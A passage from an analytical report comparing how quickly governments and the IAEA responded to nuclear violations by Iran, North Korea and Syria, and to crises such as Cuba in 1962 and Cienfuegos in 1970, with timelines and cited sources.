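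Russia and China then joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges Council action unlikely for this reason. Russia and China could not prevent a discussion, because the veto does not apply to votes on the agenda. On 27 October the Council voted 11 to 2, with Russia and China opposed, to hear the Director General, Rafael Grossi, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). As of early December, the Council had taken no further action on the report.

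Iran's ambassador to the IAEA has said that American and Israeli attacks made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". This argument has some force, since one of the governments demanding inspections bombed those sites. But Grossi told the Council that Iran has also withheld access to undamaged facilities other than Bushehr, which the argument does not explain.

Accounts differ on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says a memorandum of understanding ended it in June 2026. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), published on 1 December, refers to the war as continuing. It says a ceasefire began in April and the June agreement soon unravelled. The United States is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran is contesting passage through the Strait of Hormuz.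 Trump said in November that he did not need a deal. The same month, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met.

The agency therefore still does not know what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it last verified before the June 2025 attack. If enriched further, this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons. Grossi told the Council that remote monitoring had shown no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed plants, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. But his report of 13 November described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where the agency believes Iran keeps much of the uranium. The same complex contains a new enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the agency about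 the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it for the first time on the day Israel attacked.

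## North Korea's uranium enrichment programme

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Within six weeks, the United States and its allies had decided to cut off North Korea's fuel oil. Few of the responses described so far were as quick, but North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons and was still enlarging its enrichment plants in autumn 2026.

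Ten years earlier, the IAEA had caught North Korea hiding plutonium. Both disputes involved much the same government and inspectors, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

### Why enrichment is easier to hide

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To make plutonium, engineers run uranium fuel through a reactor, then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes how analysts saw steam and melting ice where a new North Korean reactor's cooling water entered a river, and concluded that the reactor had started up.

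Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Engineers feed the uranium as a gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, so the gas near the centre contains a slightly higher share of uranium-235. Each centrifuge makes only a small difference, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades, which can raise the share to a few percent for reactor fuel or to about 90 percent for a weapon.

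Centrifuges use little electricity and fit inside an ordinary industrial building, so satellite images may not reveal them. Analysts may learn more from a country's purchases of special steel, magnets and electrical equipment, but these don't prove that the country has built a working plant. Much of the argument in 2002 was about how far to trust such evidence.

### The plutonium dispute, 1992 to 1994

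North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, had been running for six years. North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and inspections began. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium and waste did not match their own analysis, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted.

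American intelligence had found two camouflaged sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Samples from them could have helped show how much plutonium had been separated, but North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, a procedure for seeking access beyond routine inspections. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

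The IAEA Board found North Korea in noncompliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. That was about a year after the first inspections, whereas Iran's first case took more than three years just to reach a finding of noncompliance.

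The Council's resolution carried no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, but it was still keeping inspectors out of the two sites the following January, according to a British minister's statement in Hansard (1994). In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the reactor had been used. The Board cut off most technical assistance on 10 June, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

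Former President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that month and defused the crisis. Talks followed, and the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors and related plants. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea had to comply fully with safeguards before it received the key nuclear parts for the new reactors.

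Time to action was about two years, whether measured to the Board's cut in assistance or to the freeze. The freeze mattered much more than the cut. For eight years, inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed that the reactor and reprocessing plant were idle. Two larger reactors, unfinished in 1994, decayed so badly that North Korea never resumed work on them. But the IAEA has never been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, so the original violation has still not been remedied.

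### From suspicion to the oil cut-off

The freeze covered five plutonium facilities, and the inspectors there could not have seen a centrifuge plant elsewhere. By the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was seeking enrichment technology from Pakistan, where the engineer A. Q. Khan ran a centrifuge laboratory and secretly sold its designs. In early 2000, President Clinton waived a legal requirement to certify to Congress that North Korea was not trying to acquire the ability to enrich uranium.

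In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had moved from enrichment research to a much larger effort. That November, the CIA told Congress that it had been suspicious for several years but had only recently obtained clear evidence that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge facility. It estimated that the effort had started about two years earlier. It warned that the plant might produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

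Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly raised the programme with North Korean officials in Pyongyang in early October. The United States announced on 16 October that they had acknowledged it. North Korea later denied this and said it had only claimed a right to possess nuclear weapons. On 28 October the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly concluded that the programme violated North Korea's agreements.

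The oil came through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), an international body that was also building the new reactors. On 14 November its board decided to suspend deliveries from the December shipment onwards.

Time to action was therefore about four months from the assessment in the summer of 2002, or three to four years if the suspicions of the late 1990s count as the first indication. The 2002 date is better supported, because the public record does not show how strong the earlier evidence was. It gives a detection lag of a little under two years, using the CIA's estimate of when the effort began. There is still a case for the earlier date, because North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 that it would have no enrichment facilities, so even attempts to buy the equipment were a warning.

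### How plutonium production restarted

On 12 December 2002, four weeks after KEDO's decision, North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze because the United States had suspended the oil. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave. It announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect on 11 January 2003.

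The Board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February. By then the Board no longer had inspectors in North Korea and still had no answers about enrichment. The Council expressed "concern" in April but did not impose sanctions.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in January 2004. His hosts showed him plutonium metal, as he recounts in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010). North Korea had made it from the fuel rods stored throughout the freeze, and later used it in a nuclear test.

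That test took place on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The Council could therefore act quickly once a bomb had exploded, but it had imposed no sanctions in the three years and eight months between the referral and the test.

| | Plutonium dispute | Enrichment dispute |
|---|---|---|
| First indication | Mid-1992 | Summer 2002, or the late 1990s |
| Finding | 1 April 1993, by the IAEA Board | October 2002, by the United States and two allies |
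| Referral | 1 April 1993 | 12 February 2003 |
| First real measure | June 1994 (aid cut) or autumn 1994 (freeze) | 14 November 2002 (oil suspended) |
| Council sanctions | None during the dispute | 14 October 2006, after the nuclear test |
| Time to action | About 2 years | About 4 months, or 3 to 4 years |
| Time to remedy | Open | Open |

The slower response did more to limit North Korea's weapons. The two years were mostly spent on failed demands, but ended in an arrangement that kept the known plutonium facilities shut. The oil cut-off penalised North Korea but also removed one of its reasons to maintain that arrangement.

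### The argument over 2002

Supporters of the confrontation thought the United States could not keep rewarding a government that was secretly developing a second way to make nuclear weapons. A freeze on plutonium would be worth much less if North Korea could make uranium weapons instead. Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the Agreed Framework, and Mitchell Reiss, another former American official, defended the intelligence in their article *Red-Handed* (2005).

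The Agreed Framework was heading for trouble anyway. KEDO was due to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, and North Korea had to be in full compliance before then. The IAEA had said in 2000 that it needed three to four years to check North Korea's 1992 declaration, so North Korea would have had to start cooperating by about mid-2002 at the latest. But it had refused even to discuss a programme of work, and 17 rounds of technical talks with the IAEA had produced no progress on the key issues. North Korea had a grievance too, because the first reactor was supposed to be finished in 2003 but workers did not pour its first concrete until August 2002.

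Critics objected that the United States had given up a verifiable freeze because of a programme it did not understand. Selig Harrison, an American writer on Korea, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as established fact, and that the evidence did not show North Korea could make weapons-grade uranium. Some officials also wanted to end the Agreed Framework for other reasons. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote that the intelligence gave him the means he had been looking for to end the agreement.

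The critics' case looked stronger in 2007. That February the American envoy Christopher Hill said an enrichment programme would need far more equipment than North Korea was known to have bought. Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies still had high confidence in their 2002 judgement that North Korea had been trying to acquire a production-scale capability, but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

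These statements were a retreat from only part of the accusation, though people often read them as a retreat from all of it. An agency can be sure that a country tried to buy equipment in 2001 and unsure what the country did with it later. But the lower confidence weakened the case for having put the plutonium freeze at risk.

### The centrifuge hall

On 12 November 2010, North Korean engineers took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a renovated building at Yongbyon. Hecker saw two long halls from an observation deck, which his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected North Korea to have a few small cascades. During his six previous visits, officials had denied having any enrichment programme.

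The building had once housed fuel production for the plutonium reactor, and Hecker had gone inside in February 2008 to confirm that North Korea had disabled the equipment. The engineers said they began installing the new plant in April 2009, the month the last IAEA inspectors left, and finished it a few days before Hecker saw it. No outside government or inspectorate had publicly identified the plant, although it was at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world.

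North Korea had announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. "No one believed us," an official told Hecker, according to the slides for his talk, *Return trip to North Korea* (2010).

The plant was supposed to make fuel for a small power reactor under construction nearby. Hecker thought its design fitted that purpose, but warned that North Korea could convert it to weapons production or might already have another plant elsewhere. Separative work units (SWU) measure the work needed to separate the two isotopes. His hosts gave the plant's capacity as 8,000 kilograms of SWU a year, which Hecker estimated could produce up to two tonnes of reactor fuel or 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

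The visit showed that North Korea had a serious enrichment programme, which some people had doubted. Hecker thought research might have begun in the 1970s or 1980s and accelerated through dealings with Khan in the 1990s. He noted that it usually takes much longer than 19 months to get so many centrifuges working, which suggests that the engineers had practised somewhere else first.

It did not show that the CIA had been right about a large plant coming into operation by the middle of the decade. Another suspected enrichment site, at Kangson near Pyongyang, may provide better evidence. Researchers have used old satellite images to date its main building to the early 2000s. If the building held centrifuges from the beginning, the CIA's 2002 warning was close to the truth, but no inspector has been inside to check.

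Even strong evidence of enrichment would not settle whether cutting off the oil was wise, because the plutonium was the more urgent danger. North Korea already had the fuel rods and the plant to reprocess them, and about a year after expelling the inspectors it showed a visitor plutonium metal. The CIA estimated that the uranium plant was still perhaps three years from full operation. The United States could have confronted North Korea in October 2002 and kept sending oil while it sought an inspection agreement, with a cut-off held in reserve.

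That course might have failed too. North Korea could have kept the oil and continued enriching, as it did during the later negotiations, and the dispute over the 1992 declaration would still have reached a crisis. But inspectors would probably have stayed at Yongbyon for longer, and the United States would still have had a penalty to threaten. The United States responded quickly, but it used that penalty before it had any way to stop the reactor from restarting, which left it with few further options.

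### Enrichment since 2010

The most successful later attempt at a remedy had already followed the pattern of the 1994 agreement. In February 2007, in talks with five other governments, North Korea promised to shut down Yongbyon. Inspectors returned in July and confirmed that five plutonium facilities had closed, and North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower the following year. The arrangement did not cover the enrichment programme, which North Korea still denied having, and it collapsed in April 2009, less than two years after the inspectors returned.

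Since then the IAEA has relied on satellite images and what North Korea chooses to publish, and has seen the plants grow steadily. North Korea added an annex to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in 2021 and 2022 and another to the Kangson plant in 2024. In mid-December 2024 it began a new building at Yongbyon, according to Beyond Parallel, a research project at a Washington think tank. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said publicly in June 2025 that the building resembled the Kangson plant.

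Kim Jong Un visited the new plant in June 2026, and state media published photographs. The IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility by matching the photographs with satellite images taken during construction. It could hold up to 28 cascades, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, compared with the six that Hecker's hosts described in 2010. The Kangson annex appeared to have started operating in January. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that builders had again extended the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)).

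The London research group VERTIC puts the combined capacity of the two Yongbyon plants and Kangson at 90,900 kilograms of SWU a year, more than eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate that this could produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium annually, enough for about 15 weapons at 25 kilograms each. These figures are for potential output, and without access the IAEA cannot confirm how the plants are configured or operated. North Korea is also believed to have a plant at Kusong, and a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day.

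According to Euronews (2026), Grossi told reporters in April that North Korea now has an estimated few dozen warheads. More than 24 years after the American assessment, neither the violation nor its benefit to North Korea has been reversed. Detection has improved. Grossi described the newest plant within six months of the start of construction, about a year before Kim showed it publicly, but North Korea still finished it. The country was already under several rounds of UN sanctions, and the IAEA's members responded to the latest expansion in September 2026 with a resolution of "growing concern".

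## Syria's Al Kibar reactor and the Israeli strike of 2007

The reactor at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, was a near copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Israel obtained photographs of its interior in March 2007 and destroyed it on 6 September, before it had run. The IAEA first heard of the reactor in April 2008. In June 2011 it reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

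### The building by the Euphrates

The site lay in a canyon about 900 yards from the Euphrates, far from Syria's main cities. Israeli and American officials call it Al Kibar, and the IAEA calls it Dair Alzour, after the surrounding region. American intelligence officials presented their evidence to reporters in April 2008 in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They said the building held a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner can make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

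The officials had dozens of handheld photographs of the building, inside and out. In one, the holes for control rods and fuel in the top of the reactor vessel were arranged in much the same pattern as those at Yongbyon. Analysts matched windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to satellite images, which tied the interior shots to the site. They saw no power lines, so the reactor was not meant to generate electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

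Officials cited the reactor's design as part of their evidence that North Korea had helped Syria, since no other country had built this type of reactor in 35 years. A reporter objected that the design went back to Calder Hall, an old British plant, and that Syria might have obtained it without help. The officials replied that they had evidence of a decade of contacts between the two countries. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began, and cargo from North Korea had probably reached the site in 2006.

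Syria had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement also required it to declare any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, as Spector and Cohen explain in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*. This rule was stricter than the one that applied to Iran in 2002, and Syria had broken it before construction began.

### Why nobody identified it sooner

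Construction began between 26 April and 4 August 2001, according to an IAEA report cited in *The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility* (2009). By 2001 American intelligence knew of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials, and by 2003 analysts thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. They then searched satellite images and found a large building they could not identify.

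By that time the outside of the building was finished. Thin walls and a false roof hid the outline that might have reminded analysts of Yongbyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. No cooling system, heavy ventilation or other sign of a reactor was visible from above. Analysts searched older images, but the only good ones showed the building already complete. A clear photograph from 2002 would have been far more useful, but nobody knew where to look then.

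IAEA inspectors had even less chance of finding an undeclared site unless an intelligence agency tipped them off, and no government told them about Al Kibar until after the strike.

### From the photographs to the strike

Israel began to pick up signs of Syrian nuclear activity towards the end of 2006, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, raided the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was in the city for a meeting of the IAEA Board. They took about three dozen colour photographs from his computer. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert received the findings on 8 March and decided to destroy the reactor.

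Accounts differ on when Israel told the United States about the reactor. Makovsky dates the first conversation, between the two defence ministers, to 18 April. Elliott Abrams, then responsible for the Middle East at the White House, recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the Mossad's director brought the evidence in mid-May.

President George W. Bush ordered his agencies to check the Israeli claim because American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years earlier. The CIA compared the photographs with satellite images, and imagery analysts and nuclear experts confirmed that the photographs were genuine. A CIA team assigned to challenge the finding concluded that the facility was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

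The agencies gave Bush four conclusions and attached a different degree of confidence to each:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

The officials believed the last conclusion and could think of no other use for the plutonium. They gave the conclusion only low confidence because they had found neither a plant to make the fuel nor one to extract plutonium from it. Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies were willing to say it was a weapons programme. He also expected the low-confidence judgement to leak. A safeguards complaint would have needed only the first conclusion, because an undeclared reactor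 broke Syria's agreement whatever its purpose.

Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the site. When Bush asked at a meeting on 17 June whether anyone agreed with Cheney, nobody raised a hand. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued for diplomacy. Rice feared a wider war and was also preparing a Middle East peace conference and negotiating with North Korea. Abrams thought Israel should carry out the attack.

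Under the diplomatic plan that Abrams describes, American officials would have presented the evidence to the IAEA Board, demanded that Syria stop work and admit inspectors, and gone to the Security Council if it refused. In Makovsky's version, an American envoy would have given President Bashar al-Assad an ultimatum, and the Council's five permanent members would have overseen the reactor's dismantling. Both versions kept force as an option if diplomacy failed, but Abrams considered this misleading because Assad could put a kindergarten next to the reactor once he knew it had been discovered.

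Bush told Olmert on 13 July that the United States would try diplomacy. Olmert replied that Israel would act instead, and Bush did not try to stop him. Some details of the American debate are still disputed. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011), for example, rejected the journalist Bob Woodward's version as misleading. But Israeli and American participants agree that Israel neither asked for permission nor received it.

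### How the start-up date set a deadline

Both governments expected the reactor to start soon. Once it was running, bombing it could spread radioactive material into the air and the Euphrates. Abrams recalls that the reactor was only a few months from operation when the Americans learned of it. After Syrian workers finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August, American analysts could see nothing left to build. They assumed Syria could start the reactor at any time, although they thought it would likely do weeks or months of testing first.

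The deadline affected the argument in both capitals. In Washington, several officials who drafted the options feared that Assad would prolong any talks until the reactor was running. Olmert gave Bush the same reason for rejecting the diplomatic plan. In Israel, Defence Minister Ehud Barak wanted to postpone the strike so the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. He argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. If he was right, Israel had somewhat more time than Olmert believed.

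The two men also distrusted each other. Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for an official inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war to force him from office. Barak claims, in a book reviewed in the Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light*, that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details.

The security cabinet held about six meetings over five weeks and voted to strike on 5 September. According to Abrams, a leak was imminent and would have warned Syria. Shortly after midnight, eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. The strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

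Further delay was risky because the reactor might start up. An Israeli minister who asked for another month to study the options in August 2007 had to explain what would happen if the reactor started in the meantime, whereas an American official in the Krasnoyarsk dispute could make the same request with little visible consequence.

But this was a deadline for bombing safely. Syria would have needed much longer to make a weapon, because it would have had to run the reactor and then reprocess the fuel in a plant that nobody had found. Spector and Cohen conclude that Syria was "unquestionably some time away" from having material for a bomb. There was therefore more time for inspections or sanctions than for an air strike. Israel hurried to act before the start-up date because its prime minister had decided in March to destroy the reactor.

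### The IAEA's investigation

Israel and the United States kept silent after the attack. Israeli officials thought Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could deny that there had been a reactor, and Syria did not retaliate. But the silence also gave Syria time to clear the site. Workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins and removed equipment. On 10 October they blew up what remained, and by the end of the month they had buried the debris. They then put up a new building on top.

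On 24 April 2008 the United States made its evidence public, in the briefing to reporters and in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008). The IAEA also received the information that month. American officials explained that the risk of a regional war had receded, and they hoped disclosure would help them get a fuller account of North Korea's nuclear activities.

Inspectors visited the site in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles and that the uranium came from the Israeli munitions. It refused a second visit and access to three other places that might be related to the reactor. It argued that military sites lay outside its safeguards agreement, but the agency replied that these agreements contain no such exception.

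The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (24 May 2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Given their shape and distribution, the uranium particles were unlikely to have come from munitions. Syria had said that the pumps at the site supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but workers connected them to that plant only after the strike.

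Syria's atomic energy commission had also bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the remaining deliveries after the reactor was destroyed.

Inspectors had collected much of this evidence by 2009, so the analysis alone can't explain why the assessment took until 2011. The agency kept asking Syria for documents and access. Director General Yukiya Amano said Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Syria wrote to the agency on 26 May 2011, two days after the critical report, to say it was ready to cooperate (IAEA, 2012).

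The Board nevertheless found Syria in noncompliance on 9 June and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution, according to *IAEA Board of Governors Conclude June Meeting* (2011). In Iran's first case, it had taken those two steps months apart. But the Council adopted no measure against Syria over the reactor. Abrams had expected Russia to protect Syria there. By 2011 there was also no reactor left to stop, so the most useful thing the Council could have demanded was access for inspectors.

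### How long the two responses took

| | Israel | IAEA and Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| First indication | Early March 2007 | April 2008 |
| Detection lag | 5 years 7 to 10 months | 6 years 9 months to 7 years |
| Finding | None published | 9 June 2011, after 3 years 1½ months |
| Time to action | 6 months | Open |
| Time to remedy | 6 months for the reactor | Open when the Council received the case |

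Israel acted about nine months after its own suspicions of late 2006 and about two years after the American indications of 2005. The photographs are a better starting point for measuring the response time because the earlier evidence did not show what the building was.

Measuring the institutions' response time from April 2008 is fair to the inspectors, who could not act on evidence that governments had withheld. But by then Israel had had the photographs for more than a year, and the United States had had them for about a year. The referral came four years and three months after March 2007.

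### The case for and against the strike

The main argument for the strike is that the reactor never ran. Syria gained no plutonium from six years of construction, and no wider war followed. Abrams, writing during the Syrian civil war, pointed out that the war would have been much more dangerous if Assad had had a working reactor or nuclear weapons. Israel and Syria also went ahead with Turkish-mediated peace talks in 2008.

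The legal case for the strike was weak. Under the traditional rule, a state may use force before an attack only if the attack is imminent and nothing else can prevent it. Spector and Cohen argue that an unfueled reactor did not meet that test, and that Israel had not tried diplomacy. ElBaradei, who still led the IAEA, said the attack undermined "the due process of verification".

Other governments said little about the 2007 strike. No Arab government commented, and only North Korea condemned it strongly. By contrast, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously and the United States briefly withheld fighter aircraft. Unlike Al Kibar, Osirak was a declared reactor under IAEA monitoring. Spector and Cohen suggest that governments were also losing confidence in NPT enforcement, but warn against reading their silence as approval.

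The strike also damaged the evidence. The bombs destroyed the reactor hall, and Syria removed or buried most of the rest within seven weeks. If the United States had told the IAEA immediately, inspectors could have asked for access before the demolition of 10 October. Syria would probably have refused, but its refusal would have put a violation on record while the ruins were still standing. The silence may have prevented a war, so it is hard to call a mistake, but it greatly weakened the later investigation.

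Diplomacy might not have stopped the reactor. Even if the Board had moved as fast as it did on North Korea in 1993, which was faster than it moved on Iran, Al Kibar would probably have been running before the Council voted. Inspectors might still have prevented Syria from separating plutonium, but only if Syria let them in.

### Why the strike says little about collective responses

The strike shows how fast one government can act when it feels directly threatened and already has the means. Israel did not have to persuade allies or win a vote in an international body. It could also keep its evidence secret, which mattered because disclosure could have ruined the attack. An international body usually has to show its members the evidence before they will act.

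The target was also unusually easy. Israel could destroy a single above-ground building in a neighbouring country in one night. Spector and Cohen warned in 2008 that Iran, which had about a dozen important sites, some of them underground, would be a very different military problem. Assad also preferred to deny that the reactor existed, which made retaliation less likely.

The United States is a better guide than Israel to how other governments might respond. It agreed with Israel on the facts and had a much stronger air force, and General Peter Pace told Bush that the bombing would not be much of a challenge. It still chose to go to the IAEA and the Security Council. If Israel had felt less threatened, or had been less willing to risk a war, the photographs would probably have led to negotiations in Vienna, which might not have ended before the reactor started.

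### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad lost power in late 2024, and Syria's new government agreed to let inspectors visit the suspected sites. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about a storage site that Assad's government had never declared. Grossi went there with inspectors in August. They had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, a Romanian report based on Associated Press reporting.

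Inside they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Excavation at Al Kibar had meanwhile uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. On 1 September, almost 19 years after the strike, the agency confirmed in a confidential report that Syria had been building a reactor, as ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported.

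The fuel removes one reason for the low American confidence of 2007, which was that analysts could not say how Syria would supply the reactor. It does not show what Assad intended. Grossi told reporters that the design was very efficient at making material for nuclear weapons, but that he could not judge intentions.

The discovery also lengthens the time to remedy. Israel ended the threat from the reactor in six months, but the undeclared uranium stayed outside safeguards until August 2026, more than 19 years after the Mossad obtained the photographs. Natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a nuclear weapon, but another reactor could have turned some of it into plutonium.

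IAEA cameras now watch the storage site, but Syria and Israel disagree about what should happen to the uranium. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on reporting by Axios, says that Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. The United States later brokered an agreement to remove the uranium. Days afterwards, Syria's foreign minister said it would remain under Syrian control for peaceful purposes, while an Israeli official told Washington that Israel would not accept it remaining at the site. Grossi said in September that the decision was Syria's.

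## Cases answered within days or months

Israel took six months to destroy the reactor at Al Kibar. In a few other disputes, the accused government gave way within weeks. But some of these governments gave up only part of what they had, and at least one broke its promise entirely.

The Cuban missile crisis is a useful benchmark for speed. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. The US Navy began a blockade on 24 October, so the time to action was ten days. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. No treaty banned the Soviet deployment. Few governments would want to repeat this response, since it risked nuclear war.

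### The Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, 1970

The missile crisis ended in an informal understanding that the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons out of Cuba and the United States would not invade. The two governments reaffirmed it in August 1970, but American officials were unsure what it covered. At a National Security Council meeting on 23 September 1970, President Nixon called it "nebulous", and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, said it was only a series of parallel statements, according to the minutes printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*.

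The Soviet Union then built a naval facility at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the work took place between 15 August and 15 September. Kissinger told Nixon in a memo dated 18 September, *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba* (1970), that photographs had confirmed a "probable submarine deployment base". A submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, lay beside four new mooring buoys, behind nets. An island in the bay had new barracks and a soccer field. Analysts noted the lack of a baseball field, which suggested that the occupants were Soviet rather than Cuban.

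This evidence was weaker than it sounds. The deputy defence secretary pointed out that nobody had seen submarines there, and William Hyland of Kissinger's staff warned that the United States might be "making a crisis over three barges and one submarine tender".

Nixon wanted to be firm in private and calm in public, partly because congressional elections were due in November. On 25 September the Pentagon released the details by mistake. That afternoon Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States knew about the base and would not accept it. He said that if the ships left, especially the tender, he would treat the matter as a training exercise and say no more about it.

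Two Soviet ships sailed for home the next day. On 6 October Dobrynin delivered a reply denying that the Soviet Union had done anything contrary to the understanding. The tender left on 10 October, 22 days after Kissinger's memo. The dispute lasted about half a year if we count from the construction evidence that the CIA's director dated to the spring.

Time to action cannot be measured in this case because the United States never imposed a penalty. Nixon's advisers had discussed a blockade, mining the harbour and moving bombers to Turkey, but the warning made these measures unnecessary.

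The remedy was incomplete. According to the State Department, the Soviets now accepted that the understanding covered missile submarines, which a senior American diplomat considered "a major gain". But *Status of Soviet Submarine Support Facilities at Cienfuegos, Cuba* (1970), a November assessment, says that a tender was in Cuban waters and could give nuclear-powered submarines limited support. In August 1973 the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1973) identified a nuclear-powered submarine armed with cruise missiles at the Cienfuegos mooring. The American note of 9 October 1970 had not ruled out such visits, because cruise-missile submarines had already called at Cuban ports without an American protest.

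### South Africa's test site in the Kalahari, 1977

South Africa did not belong to the NPT in 1977, so its preparations for a nuclear test broke neither a treaty nor an informal understanding. A Soviet satellite found the test site in the Kalahari on 30 July, and a second photographed it on 6 August, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter and other Western leaders. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) quotes his request for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear weapons state from emerging.

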